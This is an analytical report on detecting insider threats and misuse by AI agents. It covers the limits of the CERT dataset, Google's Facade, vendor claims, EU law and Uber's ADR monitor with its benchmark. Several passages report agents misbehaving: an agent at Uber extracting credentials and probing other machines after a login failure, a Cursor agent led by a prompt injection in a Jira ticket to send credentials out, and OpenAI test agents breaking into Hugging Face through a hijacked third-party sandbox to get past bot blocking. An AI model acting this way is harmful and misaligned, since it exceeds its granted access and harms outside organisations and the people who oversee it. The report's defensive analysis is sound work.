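*A Bayesian Correlated Equilibrium for Early Insider-Threat Detection* uses release 6.2 and tests whether the system intervenes before the data leaves, which is a more useful question. It reports detecting up to 28.3% of insiders in time, with false positives below 1.6%. Two comparison detectors caught almost none in time. If both percentages count people, 28.3% of five insiders is 1.4, so the figure must be an average over several runs. A false-positive rate of 1.6% would then mean flagging 64 honest employees for every one or two thieves stopped.

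In studies that score single events, the targets are even rarer. *Insight-LLM* (2025) counts 7,316 abnormal activities among 32.8 million in release 4.2, or about one in 4,500. It trains on data from 2010 and tests on data from January to June 2011, which resembles real use because a deployed tool has only past data to train on. *RMSL* (2025) splits the data by time in much the same way.

*MambaITD* (2025) scores each employee's activity by day. It uses 80% of the data for training and 20% for testing, and adds artificial examples of rare malicious behaviour to the training data. If such a split is random, a model can train on the Tuesday of a week-long theft and be tested on the Wednesday, which can inflate its test score. Splitting the data by date reduces this problem, although an insider who is active before and after the dividing date can still appear in both sets.

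Jurišić and Tomičić consider it nearly impossible to say which method is best because studies differ so much in how they split their data and how many harmless examples they include. They also found that studies rarely report how long detection took or how many alerts an analyst would have to review to find one insider, both of which a company would need to know before buying a detection tool.

### What a high score on CERT data leaves open

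Glasser and Lindauer had no comparable real data, so they chose most of their dataset's parameters ad hoc. They say that the data can, at best, be used to confirm that a tool detects threats matching the producers' own ideas of normal and malicious behaviour. For example, it can be used to test whether a tool finds the top 0.1% of users of removable drives, but not whether those people are more likely to be thieves.

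The comparison with a census form applies well to intent. Synthetic forms can show whether software reads handwriting correctly, but making forms that test whether it can tell the writer's state of mind would be difficult or impossible.

Real staff are also less predictable than simulated ones. Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues (2024) argue in *Facade* that CERT's random sampling makes normal behaviour far too regular, so studies may underestimate false positives. When the DARPA programme moved on to real data, Glasser and Lindauer likewise noticed that it was much messier than their simulated data.

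Results can fall sharply even between two simulations. Kausar and colleagues' system had a per-person precision of 97% in a simulated company they built themselves, but 58% on CERT. They also trained an email classifier on messages from the energy company Enron and tested it on synthetic emails from a different kind of workplace. It flagged nothing at first, and when they lowered the threshold enough to catch the suspicious emails, it flagged every message.

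New forms of misconduct are even harder to test for, because a detector can get a perfect score on the CERT data by recognising just five scenarios. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) notes that the data lacks social engineering, attacks on login services and thefts that assemble data in several stages. The data also lacks team chats, work tickets and code reviews, which now record much of what office workers do.

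The simulated employees work in 2010 and 2011, so none of them has an AI agent. An agent could change the sales employee's baseline. If the agent opens an average of 300 customer files a day for routine reports, with a standard deviation of 100, the day with 400 files is only one standard deviation above average. The employee could copy the whole customer list by hand and stay within their normal range. A separate baseline for the agent would prevent this only if the company can tell which of them opened each file.

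### Facade, tested on Google's own staff

Evaluations on real company data are rare. *Simulating Malicious Insiders in Real Host-Monitored User Data* (Wallnau, Lindauer and colleagues, 2014) inserted fictional misconduct into records of real computer use. *RedChronos* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents a log-analysis system built around a language model. Some of the researchers are based at the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu, but the paper compares the system's accuracy with that of other methods on synthetic data, CERT releases 4.2 and 5.2.

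The strongest exception is Facade, which Google has used since 2018 to look for employees who access documents, database tables and internal websites that don't fit their work. The system describes each resource by who has opened it before, and each employee by their job and the people they meet with, review code with or share a manager with. It then scores how badly the employee and the resource match.

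Google has few confirmed thieves to learn from, so Kantchelian and colleagues train the model on ordinary activity. They take real pairs of employee and resource, then create artificial pairs by matching one employee's context with a resource that somebody else opened. The model learns to tell real pairs from artificial ones. Kantchelian and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, a perfectly trained model ranks events by a quantity called lift:

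$$\text{lift}(a, c) = \frac{P(a \mid c)}{P(a)}$$

Here $a$ is the access and $c$ is the employee's context. Suppose pricing documents account for one in 1,000 accesses across the company, one in 100 by sales staff and one in 100,000 by hardware engineers. The lift is 10 for sales staff and 0.01 for engineers, so an engineer who opens a pricing document gets a suspicious score. Because the formula doesn't include purpose, an engineer helping the sales team with a product launch gets the same score as one selling secrets.

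For the test, fifteen Google employees spent two weeks looking for sensitive information outside their normal work, such as plans for a new device or unpublished AI research. They chose their own methods and took no data out of the company. Kantchelian and colleagues trained the model on a year of activity that ended 90 days before the exercise, then searched for the volunteers among more than 100,000 employees. Each day they ranked everyone by the previous week's activity and assumed analysts would audit the ten highest-ranked people they hadn't audited in the past seven days.

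At ten audits a day, Facade found three or four of the fifteen volunteers, a recall of 20% to 27%. With so few volunteers, the true recall could be between about 5% and 55%. Ten audits a day cover less than 0.01% of the workforce, which is the basis for the low false-positive rate in the abstract. If all the volunteers were active in the same two weeks, analysts would have audited up to 140 people to find three or four of them, a precision of about 3%.

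The abstract also gives a false-positive rate of 0.0003% for single events, which is the share of all events that analysts would have to audit before reaching the highest-ranked attack event. Google records about 10 billion events a year after removing duplicates, so analysts would have to audit about 80 events a day. Kantchelian and colleagues consider continuous auditing of single events too expensive, so they rank people instead.

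These results are much weaker than typical results on release 4.2, but they are far more believable. They probably still overstate Facade's performance, for two reasons. The volunteers were told to look outside their normal work, which is what Facade detects. Kantchelian and colleagues also assume that an analyst who audits an attacker will recognise the attack. The analyst makes the final judgement of intent, and the experiment didn't measure how often analysts get it right.

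Facade would be little help with the sales employee, because opening customer files is part of a sales employee's job. Kantchelian and colleagues say Facade can't detect a malicious action that looks like everyday work, such as an employee misusing files directly relevant to their job.

They also say that the current design doesn't apply to AI agents, because agents have no meetings or managers to build a context from. An agent using an employee's account would presumably inherit the employee's context and get the same score.

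Agents might weaken another part of the design. Facade discards a suspicious event if several employees with similar colleagues did something similar at about the same time, on the assumption that an attacker can't easily compromise several people at once. But a prompt injection in a shared document could make a whole team's agents open the same unusual files in one afternoon. The filter might then treat the attack as a team project, though nobody appears to have tested this.

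### DTEX's claim to infer intent

DTEX, a company that sells insider-risk software, announced in June 2026 that its new product could separate human actions from those of AI agents and "infer both human and AI agent intent". DTEX (2026) said the product was in private preview, with wider release expected in the following quarter. The announcement and two product pages, DTEX's *AI Agent Oversight* and DTEX's *AI agent oversight with endpoint behavioral intelligence*, name these main signals:

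- the process tree;
- the prompts and later instructions that led to an action, and the employee who gave them;
- the path of a task across applications when an agent uses the mouse and keyboard;
- the employee's and the agent's past behaviour, including access to sensitive data, contact with outside services and gradual changes.

The Sophos cases make the first signal credible, but the evidence can be narrow. DTEX's own threat advisory, *Uncovering the Top Risks of AI Agents and How to Mitigate Them*, examines an agent that operates a computer by simulating mouse clicks and typing. The agent's activity looked the same as a person's, even in the parent process. DTEX identified the agent because a program called "operate" started Python, and it attributed everything between that program's start and end to the agent.

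That rule works in the example because the employee can do almost nothing else on the computer while the agent is running. It would fail for an agent that works in the background while the employee types. DTEX says on one of its product pages that it can also recognise agents by their behaviour, without a list of program names. The behavioural twins of Canale and Soulis would be an obvious test of that claim, but DTEX reports no such test.

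According to the advisory, DTEX can read the prompts given to a browser agent only if it inspects web traffic and has a rule for the website. An agent on a site without a rule may therefore leave much less evidence.

Prompts are the most useful of these signals for judging intent. The advisory mentions an investigation in which no technical evidence linked a person to activity on the company's servers, and their conversations with an AI tool were the turning point. A prompt such as "find files my manager won't notice are missing" would be strong evidence of intent, but "put my customer files in this folder before Friday" fits both the theft and the handover. An employee who knows that the company reads prompts is also unlikely to type the first one.

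None of these four DTEX documents gives a precision, recall or false-positive rate, or cites an independent test. The announcement says that the product "dramatically reduces false positives" but gives no before-and-after figures. It describes one unnamed early customer whose agent was exposing sensitive data while staying within its permissions. It also says that early deployments saved each analyst more than 40 hours a month, but this measures workload rather than accuracy, since analysts could save the same time by accepting wrong conclusions faster.

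Microsoft makes a more modest claim for Purview Insider Risk Management, its tool for the same market. According to its documentation, the tool identifies potential risks, whether malicious or inadvertent, which leaves an investigator to judge intent. A policy for departing employees can start when HR records a resignation. The tool then scores the employee's activity, compares it with what is usual for that employee or the organisation, and looks for sequences such as downloading files, renaming them, sending them out and deleting the copies. By default, it hides the employee's name from the people reviewing alerts. This may reduce prejudice, but the handover in the earlier example would still match the sequence. The documentation covers how to adjust thresholds but does not appear to give the share of alerts that are correct.

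### When the score is wrong about a named employee

After a false alert, a stranger could read the sales employee's emails and prompts, HR could delay their departure, or a lawyer could write to their new employer. *A Bayesian Correlated Equilibrium for Early Insider-Threat Detection* models this kind of harm by assuming that repeated interventions leave an employee feeling worse off and more willing to take risks. If that is right, a tool that repeatedly challenges honest people could help create the disgruntled employees it is meant to detect.

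The EU AI Act classes AI intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour as high-risk. The Act exempts some listed systems that pose little risk, but never those that profile people, and a behavioural risk score for a named employee almost certainly counts as profiling. A vendor could still argue that its product is intended to detect data theft, not to evaluate workers. That argument weakens if managers use the score to decide whom to discipline.

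The high-risk duties don't apply yet. They were due to apply to workplace systems from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for workplace monitoring and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. From December 2027, employers using a high-risk monitoring system will have to inform the affected workers and their representatives beforehand, assign trained people to oversee it, and keep the logs they control for at least six months.

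The EU's General Data Protection Regulation already applies. An employer needs a lawful basis for the monitoring, and consent is rarely suitable because employees can't easily refuse. Employers more often rely on a legitimate interest in security, which they must weigh against employees' privacy. They must tell employees about the monitoring, collect no more than they need and, where the risk to employees is likely to be high, assess that risk before they start. Recording every prompt in case one reveals a motive would be hard to justify under these rules. National employment law may add conditions, such as a works council's agreement.

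The regulation also restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects. A company generally couldn't dismiss the sales employee automatically because of a score of 90. Someone with the authority to reject the score has to look at the evidence, including the manager's email about the handover. An analyst who approves every score above 80 without opening the file would not meet that requirement.

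## Judging an agent's actions against the user's request: Uber's deployment

When an employee asks an agent to copy 400 customer files, the agent's software often saves the request, whereas an employee who copies them by hand usually doesn't write down why. If the company collects these requests, it can compare them with what the agent did.

Uber judges the actions of its employees' coding agents against the user's request with a system called Agentic AI Detection and Response (ADR). Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe the system in *ADR*, a conference paper from May. Eleven of the twelve researchers have an Uber affiliation, so this is largely a company's account of its own system. By May, Uber had used ADR for more than ten months, on over 7,200 machines and with over 10,000 agent sessions a day.

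ADR's current scale is less clear. The conference slides, *ADR* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026), report 30,000 machines and more than 200,000 sessions a day. A later announcement by Uber's chief technology officer, quoted in State of AI's *Uber Open-Sources The Security System It Built* (2026), reports more than 50,000 sessions a day. The two counts may cover different kinds of session.

### What the sensor collects

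ADR's sensor is a small program that reads the records that agents such as Cursor, Cline and Claude Code keep on the employee's machine. It pieces together each session from four kinds of information:

- the user's prompts, which contain the request;
- the agent's recorded reasoning, meaning any text in which the model explains its plan;
- each call to a tool, with the details the agent sent and the result it got back;
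- the environment, including the installed software packages and the tool servers the agent could use.

Many of these tools connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to reach outside tools and data.

Li and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise a ticket in Jira, a system for tracking work. The agent reads the user's SSH keys, which are files that let a program log in to other computers, and then makes a web request. EDR software could record the file access and the connection, but many legitimate programs do both. The actions look much more suspicious once an analyst can read the prompt, because summarising a ticket doesn't require SSH keys.

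The recorded reasoning is weaker evidence than the prompt. In *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, a survey of 90 studies, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) classify reasoning as available only when the agent explicitly exposes it, and warn that detailed logs may not provide enough evidence. If the model wrote that it needed the keys to open an attachment, an analyst could check whether the ticket had one, but the explanation might still leave out what led to the choice.

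The sensor runs once an hour, so the SSH keys could have left the company long before anyone examined the session. Li and colleagues considered a gateway instead, a checkpoint that agents' traffic to models and tools must pass through. A gateway can stop a request immediately, but they say it misses information about the agent's environment and requires changes to the agents' software. Uber also has a gateway that checks agents' calls to models for prompt injection and removes personal data.

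Local records have gaps too. An employee's own Python script may not save its prompts, and the sensor needs a separate reader for each product's file format. For the products the sensor covers, Uber relies on records that the agent's own software wrote, as Elastic does with Cursor's hooks.

### When a mismatch is innocent and a match is not

A mismatch between the request and the actions shows that something needs an explanation. It doesn't show that anyone meant harm. These are four ways in which an agent could come to copy the 400 customer files:

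| Request and cause | Do the actions match the request? | Did anyone intend harm? |
|---|---|---|
| The employee asks for all 400 files for a handover | Yes | No |
| The employee asks for all 400 files to take to a competitor | Yes | Yes, the employee |
| The employee asks for three customers' files, but the agent copies the whole folder | No | No |
| The employee asks for a summary, but a prompt injection makes the agent send the files out | No | Yes, an outsider |

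Comparing the request with the actions would reveal the agent's overreach and the prompt injection, but not the theft, because in that case the agent did exactly what the employee asked.

Hu and colleagues describe an innocent mismatch at Uber that closely resembled an attack. An agent could not log in because a certificate had expired. It should have asked the user to log in again, but instead it extracted credentials, found SSH keys and explored other development machines, which set off EDR alerts. Nobody had told it to steal anything, and it was apparently still trying to finish its task. A security team would still want to stop the agent, but would be wrong to accuse the employee.

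Requests are also often vague. Hu and colleagues mention a user who asked for a "cleanup" and an agent that deleted all the files. Whether the deletion matches the request depends on what the user meant, which isn't clear from the prompt. Employees use agents partly to avoid specifying each step, so a detector that treated every unexpected step as a violation would interrupt a lot of useful work.

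### Quick screening, then slower analysis

Examining every session in detail with a language model would be expensive, so ADR works in two stages. In the first, a model checks each session for warning signs, such as text that resembles a prompt injection, access to credentials or a change in permissions. Its instructions are to close only clearly benign sessions and send the rest to the second stage.

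In the second stage, another model investigates the remaining sessions and decides which checks each one needs. It can read a tool's source code to find out what the tool really does, look up known attack methods, and check the company's security policies. In the Jira example, it could check whether the ticket tool needs to read SSH keys and whether company policy allows an agent to open them.

Before deployment, Uber also uses a program called the Explorer to create difficult attacks. It changes the details of known attacks, runs the new versions in an isolated environment and keeps those with the highest scores:

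$$F = \varepsilon \times \sigma \times \tau^{1.2}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ measures how far the attack gets, $\sigma$ how harmless it looks and $\tau$ how much damage it could do. Because the three are multiplied, a damaging attack still scores low if it looks obviously suspicious. The Explorer adds the most useful attacks to the library that the second stage uses.

### The benchmark

Li and colleagues tested ADR on 302 tasks, 42 malicious and 260 benign. The agent made an average of 28.5 tool calls per task. Together, the tasks used 133 tool servers and covered 17 attack techniques.

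The researchers adapted some of the benchmark's tasks from earlier benchmarks, used GPT-4 to write new benign ones, and built the malicious ones from their list of attack techniques. They describe the benchmark as derived from Uber's real activity, but the tasks are not a sample of employees' sessions. Some "malicious" tasks violate company policy but are not inherently harmful. The benchmark therefore measures whether ADR recognises forbidden or dangerous behaviour, and only partly whether it recognises a harmful purpose.

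For comparison, Li and colleagues ran three other detectors. ALRPHFS compares an agent's behaviour with 301 known attack patterns and sends unclear cases to a language model. GuardAgent uses a language model to check behaviour against 47 security policies, and Meta's LlamaFirewall combines a prompt classifier with a set of rules.

| Detector | Attacks detected, of 42 | Benign tasks flagged, of 260 | Precision | Recall | Average time per task |
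|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADR | 28 | 0 | 100% | 67% | 18.5 seconds |
| ALRPHFS | 17 | 34 | 33% | 40% | 9.2 seconds |
| GuardAgent | 9 | 30 | 23% | 21% | 9.4 seconds |
| LlamaFirewall | 8 | 40 | 17% | 19% | 93.8 seconds |

ADR was clearly the best of the four here, but it still missed 14 attacks. According to State of AI, the chief technology officer announced the zero false positives but not the 67% recall.

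ADR's results also varied by type of attack. It detected all nine attacks that bypassed security controls or disrupted operations, but only one of the five that abused permissions. Permission abuse includes agents using their legitimate access to reach data outside the scope of their work, similar to the case in which an agent copied 400 files instead of three customers' files. Five attacks are too few to estimate a reliable detection rate, but the result gives little reason to trust ADR to catch such cases.

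The comparison somewhat favoured ADR because it had access to a library organised around the same 17 techniques the researchers used to write the attacks. The library doesn't explain all of ADR's lead, since recall without it fell to 58.5%, still well above that of the other detectors. Removing the tools' source code reduced recall to 57%, with about five false alerts, judging from the published scores. Removing the company's policies made almost no difference. Li and colleagues suggest that most of the attacks broke obvious security rules, so the benchmark is probably a poor test of how well ADR applies policies particular to one company.

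ADR's lead was smaller on AgentDojo, a public prompt-injection benchmark with 38 malicious and 55 benign tasks. ADR detected all 38 attacks with three false alerts. ALRPHFS detected 32, also with three false alerts, and LlamaFirewall detected 37 but flagged 21 benign tasks. LlamaFirewall had detected fewer than a fifth of the attacks on the other benchmark, so a detector's recall on prompt injection is a poor guide to its recall on other attacks.

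The tests used GPT-4o for screening and Claude Sonnet 4 for the slower analysis. Both models are old as of late 2026, and newer ones might detect more of the attacks.

### What happens without the screening stage

Li and colleagues also sent every task directly to the slower analysis. Recall rose from 67% to 80.5%, while precision fell from 100% to 94.3% because ADR flagged two benign tasks. The average cost per task rose from 2.4 to 3.1 cents, and the average time rose from 18.5 to 28.1 seconds.

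A recall of 80.5% fits 33 attacks out of 41, so one malicious task was apparently missing from this run. Even so, the slower analysis found about five attacks that ADR had missed with screening in place. The first stage is supposed to escalate anything doubtful, so these misses suggest that some attacks look clearly benign in a quick check.

Whether screening is worthwhile depends on how many sessions a company has. Two false alerts in 260 benign tasks is a rate of 0.8%. A small company could perhaps accept that to find more attacks. At 200,000 sessions a day, there would be over 1,500 false alerts daily, and the extra analysis would cost about $1,400 a day.

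### Zero errors in 260 tasks

Even with screening, the benchmark can't establish that ADR's false-positive rate is zero. If the benign tasks were a random sample of ordinary sessions, the highest rate $F$ that would still have a 5% chance of producing no errors is:

$$(1-F)^{260} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad F \approx 0.0115$$

The result is therefore consistent with a false-positive rate of up to about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. At that upper limit, 10,000 benign sessions would produce about 115 false alerts. If each took analysts 10 to 20 minutes, as in *SherAgent*'s user study, they would spend 19 to 38 hours on them.

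Precision could then be far below 100%. If those 10,000 benign sessions were accompanied by ten attacks, ADR would detect about seven of them at a recall of 67%, and roughly 6% of its alerts would be correct. The benchmark doesn't show this because attacks make up 14% of its tasks.

The 1.2% figure is an upper limit, so the true rate may well be lower. But it may also be higher, because real sessions can differ from the tasks that GPT-4 and researchers wrote. On AgentDojo, ADR flagged three of the 55 benign tasks, or 5.5%. The paper's abstract reports three false alarms "out of 93 tasks", which makes the rate look lower because 38 of those tasks were attacks and could not produce a false alarm.

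### What Uber's analysts found

In production, ADR sends suspicious sessions to human analysts. They labelled 34% as true positives, 17% as true positives without malice and 49% as false positives. Precision was therefore 51% counting every correct identification of risky behaviour, or 34% excluding the non-malicious group.

The non-malicious group consisted mainly of Uber's security testers, whose job is to attack the company's systems. ADR had recognised the behaviour correctly, but their purpose was legitimate. To tell a tester from an attacker, an analyst needs to know the person's role and what the company has authorised them to test. Li and colleagues conclude that a detector should take account of who the user is. That would reduce unnecessary alerts, but could make it easier for a tester to steal data unnoticed.

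A true positive didn't necessarily involve malice either. The most common kind was a password, access key or other credential that an employee had inadvertently shared outside the company's network. The 34% therefore includes these accidents, and the paper doesn't give the share of alerts in which somebody meant harm.

Most of the false positives came from long sessions with a lot of context, such as an agent analysing a large codebase. The agent may have good reasons to read configuration files, run commands and contact outside services, but these sessions give the detector much more material that could look suspicious.

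Li and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference between the benchmark and production. The first is that the benchmark is meant to cover many kinds of attack, whereas at Uber exposed secrets are fairly common and most other attacks are extremely rare. The second is that many of the 49% are cautious referrals of complicated sessions that an analyst later finds benign, so they are not false positives in the benchmark's sense.

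The first explanation is convincing, because a low base rate reduces precision and Hu and colleagues also call prompt injection "surprisingly rare" in production. The second matters for comparing the two figures, because the review queue may contain sessions that the benchmark would not have counted as alerts. But analysts have just as much work either way, since they still have to read a long session to find that nothing was wrong.

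The two results are compatible. For example, if ADR sent analysts 100 of 10,000 sessions, 49 would be false positives, a false-positive rate of about 0.5%. A detector with that rate would have a 28% chance of making no errors on 260 benign tasks. Li and colleagues don't report how many alerts the analysts received, so the actual rate is unknown.

Recall in production is also unknown, because nobody can count the attacks that both ADR and the analysts missed. Uber tested ADR on two simulated attacks. In one, part of an internal security exercise, an attacker gave the agent a tool for running commands and told it to download and run a program, claiming that this was a test. In the other, a malicious email automatically created a Jira ticket containing hidden instructions. Cursor read the ticket, searched the laptop for credentials and sent them out. ADR detected both attacks and linked the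 steps of each. This shows that it can reconstruct a complicated attack, but not how often it would.

Uber's public software release, *ADR*, includes the sensor, the detector and the benchmark, so other companies can repeat the benchmark and try the detector on their own sessions. The release leaves out the Explorer and the software that blocks actions.

### Hooks and the credential filter

Finding exposed credentials after the fact gave Uber more alerts than people could review, and the credential had often left the company by the time an alert appeared. Uber could replace the password or key, but it could not undo the disclosure. The company therefore added a filter that checks prompts before the agent sends them.

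Like Elastic's logging script, Uber's filter runs from a hook in the agent's loop. Elastic's script approves every step, but Uber's filter can block a prompt.

The filter doesn't use a language model. It looks for patterns that known types of credentials follow, such as a fixed opening followed by a certain number of characters. It also measures entropy, or how random a piece of text is. The usual formula is:

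$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of the text made up of character $i$. The word "password" has an entropy of 2.75 bits per character, while a string of 20 different characters has about 4.3. Access keys are usually random, so high entropy suggests that a string may be a key. Random file identifiers can also have high entropy, so such a filter may, for example, treat one as a key by mistake.

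Across hundreds of thousands of sessions, the filter flagged 212 different strings, of which 206 were real credentials, a precision of 97.2%. With this many cases, the true precision is probably between 94% and 99%. But Li and colleagues count each string once, so the number of times the filter interrupted someone is unknown. If an employee used the same harmless string in 50 prompts, the filter could have interrupted them 50 times, but the string would count as only one error.

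They also don't report recall. *It's 11 PM; do you know what your agents are up to?*, an article about the software's release, misreads the precision figure when it says that ADR blocked 97.2% of the secrets about to leave laptops. The filter may have missed many other credentials, particularly keys in an unfamiliar format or passwords that are ordinary words.

A filter on prompts can also miss a credential that the agent reads from a file later in the session. Anthropic's *Inference hooks* (2026) describes a newer kind of hook that checks the results of tool calls as well as prompts. Before Claude receives either, Anthropic sends it to a server that the customer controls, which must allow or deny it. Claude Code's earlier hooks run on the employee's machine, while the new ones work from Anthropic's side and also cover chat and Claude Cowork. Anthropic supplies only the hook, so accuracy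 depends on the customer's own DLP software.

### Why a credential is easier to block than a bad purpose

The filter can recognise a credential largely from the string itself. It doesn't have to determine why an employee pasted an access key into a prompt, because the key shouldn't go to an outside AI service whether the employee was careless or malicious. An analyst can also check the decision with some certainty by finding out whether the key is real.

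Judging purpose may require information from outside the session, such as a manager's approval of the handover. Two analysts who read the same session could reasonably disagree about its purpose, which also makes it hard to tell whether a detector was right.

Mistakes are also easier to correct with credentials. If the filter blocks a harmless string, the employee can usually remove or disguise it and resend the prompt, but there may be nothing specific to change when a detector wrongly flags a whole task as having an illegitimate purpose.

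Speed is another obstacle to checking actions in real time. ADR took an average of 29.7 seconds to process each session that went through its slower analysis, which hardly matters when the analysis runs after the session. Running a check of that length before each of the 28.5 tool calls in an average benchmark task would add about 14 minutes. A real-time system would need to use shorter checks or reserve the long ones for a few risky actions.

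Simple patterns can't replace the slower analysis, though. Li and colleagues say such patterns fail when detection depends on what a tool does or how several steps fit together. In the Jira example, a filter that checked only the user's prompt would find a harmless request for a summary.

### The privacy cost of keeping prompts

Uber keeps ADR's telemetry for 13 months. The data is encrypted, and automated scanning removes passwords and other secrets from the stored records "where possible". Only security staff have access, and they should see no more than they need. Uber's legal, privacy and risk teams reviewed the system before deployment.

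The records can still reveal a lot about employees. The sample record in *ADR Sensor*, Uber's documentation for the sensor, includes the employee's username, the computer's name, the whole conversation and the result of each tool call, which can be the text of a file the agent read. Elastic chose not to log prompts, replies or file contents, so it collects much less about what its employees are thinking and working on.

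Hu and colleagues say that a significant number of sessions involve personal use, and recommend monitoring these sessions without blocking them by default. Monitoring still reduces employees' privacy. If an employee asks an agent to improve a CV or explain a medical letter, the security team could keep a copy of the document for over a year.

The amount of data adds to the risk. At 10,000 sessions a day, 13 months of records cover about four million sessions, and at 200,000 a day, almost 80 million. An attacker who gained access to the records would find employees' conversations, parts of the company's source code and any secrets the scanning had missed. Managers might also want to use the prompts to score employees, even though Uber collected them for security.

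A company may discover a theft months after it happened, so it has good reason to keep some records for 13 months. ADR doesn't need every prompt for that long, because it can compare a request with the agent's actions soon after a session ends. A company could delete the text of ordinary sessions after a few weeks and keep only the suspicious ones, along with a list of the files and tools that agents used. But it would lose evidence about attacks that nobody noticed at the time. Li and colleagues don't say how often Uber has needed old prompts, which would be the best evidence for or against keeping them.

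### Agent DLP and the user's business purpose

Bedrock Data, a data security company, sells Agent DLP, a product that is supposed to make this kind of judgement while the agent is working. According to Bedrock Data, the first version, released in July 2026, checked the type of data, the identity behind the request and company policy each time an agent sent a request to a tool or received a response. It could then allow, change or block the action. In one of Bedrock Data's examples, a customer-support agent retrieves a customer's address, card number and social security number, and Agent DLP blocks the call.

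In November, Bedrock Data announced that Agent DLP now also infers the "business purpose behind the task" and judges the agent's actions against it, according to Help Net Security's *Bedrock Data enhances AI agent governance with intent-aware DLP*. Agent DLP considers each action in light of earlier ones, then reviews the whole session. It works through hooks in Claude Code and Codex, and through gateways. If an action puts sensitive data at risk, the product can alert the security team, mask part of the data or block the action.

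Considering the whole session can catch disclosures that checking each step separately would miss. For example, an agent might retrieve a patient's name in one step, a date of birth in another and a diagnosis in a third. Each step could be acceptable alone, but together they identify the patient and the illness. Agent DLP can mask one of the three details, which may let the employee finish the task without seeing the full combination. To do this, it must recognise types of data and keep track of earlier steps, but it doesn't need to infer what the employee wanted.

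Inferring a business purpose reliably is much harder. An employee who plans to take the customer list to a competitor can tell the agent that the files are for a handover. If Agent DLP relies on this explanation, the copying could look more legitimate than it would have with no stated purpose. But flagging handovers as suspicious would interrupt honest employees. Bedrock Data doesn't explain how the product would distinguish true explanations from false ones.

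The announcement gives no precision, recall or false-positive rate for the inferred purpose or for the decisions to block, and describes no test. It quotes an executive at a customer, Housecall Pro, and an unnamed security chief at a private equity firm. Both say the product helps their teams move fast, but neither says how many tasks it blocked or what share of those blocks were correct. Uber's results are far from perfect, but they show how many attacks ADR missed on the benchmark and how often analysts disagreed with its alerts. BigID (2026) makes a similar claim about checking agents' behaviour against their intent, also without error rates.

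Shimmin, an analyst at Futurum, a research firm that works with many technology companies, is generally positive about Bedrock Data's product. But when the first version came out, he wrote in *Can Legacy Data Security Survive the Velocity of Autonomous AI Agents?* (2026) that the company still had to prove the product classifies data accurately enough at scale to avoid wrongly blocking agents. He expects developers to bypass security controls that wrongly block them too often. The November version adds a second possible source of error, because the product can now classify the data correctly and still misjudge the purpose.

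A customer could measure both errors before allowing Agent DLP to block anything. The security team would set it to only send alerts, then ask employees and their managers about a random sample of the tasks it flagged and the tasks it allowed. Anthropic's inference hooks have a similar trial setting that allows every request. Customers can then introduce blocking for a small percentage of requests at a time.

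## Two incidents in which an agent's access had to be identified: Hugging Face and Australia's Medicare portal

In mid-2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of two organisations that had no part in the tests. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, noticed the intrusion and concluded that agents were responsible, but could not tell whose. The Australian agency that runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance, learned of the intrusion into its systems from OpenAI almost twelve weeks after it happened.

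Both organisations faced outside agents, so they lacked much of the evidence an employer could have. They had only their own server records, with no process tree from the agent's machine, no delegated token naming a user and an agent, and no saved copy of the user's request to compare with the agent's actions. Those records are still relevant to cases inside a company, because a file store receives much the same requests from an employee's agent as from a stranger's. OpenAI's experience is even more relevant, because the agents were its own and started inside its network.

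### From the intrusion to OpenAI's admission

The main dates for Hugging Face come from the company's own disclosure, OpenAI's statements and an outside investigation of the agents' behaviour:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7–8 July | OpenAI launches tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether AI can exploit known software flaws |
| 10 July | One agent finds working Hugging Face credentials that somebody had exposed online |
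| 11 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's systems, and about 700 join in |
| 12 July | Many of the agents stop at the same moment, for reasons the investigators could not establish |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts out the rest |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without naming an operator |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that the intrusion came from its evaluation |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to a language model that sorts the company's security alerts. The system flagged the intrusion by connecting several alerts, none of which was enough to reveal it alone. The company then used AI agents to reconstruct what had happened from a log of more than 17,000 events, which took hours instead of the days it would normally have expected. Commercial models refused to help because the log was full of attack commands, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2,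 a model it could run on its own machines. The disclosure doesn't say how many false alerts the detection system produces in an ordinary week.

OpenAI was investigating at the same time but didn't know that the two cases were connected. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructs how OpenAI discovered the connection from a talk the company gave in August. After its internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. Neither company had traced the traffic from one end to the other.

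### Why Hugging Face blamed an autonomous agent

Hugging Face based its conclusion on the thousands of separate actions and on their source, many short-lived sandboxes (isolated computing environments). The servers controlling the intrusion also moved automatically from one public service to another. The software looked to Hugging Face like a harness built for security research with agents.

The number of actions is only weak evidence that an AI agent was responsible. If the 17,000 events were spread evenly over a 48-hour weekend, there were about six a minute. No single person could keep that up, but an ordinary attack script easily could, and conventional software can also create and discard sandboxes. These signs distinguish automation from manual work much better than they distinguish an AI agent from a script, the same difficulty Canale and Soulis described with behavioural twins. Traces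 of an agent harness would point more specifically to an AI agent, but Hugging Face doesn't describe them. Its conclusion turned out to be correct, though an outsider could not have checked it from the disclosure.

Hugging Face also wrote that an agent system drove the intrusion "end to end", which implies that nobody was steering it. Server records can't establish that, because they would look the same if a person had occasionally sent the agents private instructions.

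The network addresses didn't identify the operator either. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that Hugging Face had rejected some early requests as bot traffic because they came from an OpenAI server. To get around this, the agents used a sandbox at Modal, a cloud computing provider, that belonged to a customer they had also hacked. Tracing the traffic back from Hugging Face would therefore have led to another victim, as would tracing the stolen credentials, which belonged to existing Hugging Face accounts.

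| Question | Hugging Face's answer on 16 July | What OpenAI's records later showed |
|---|---|---|
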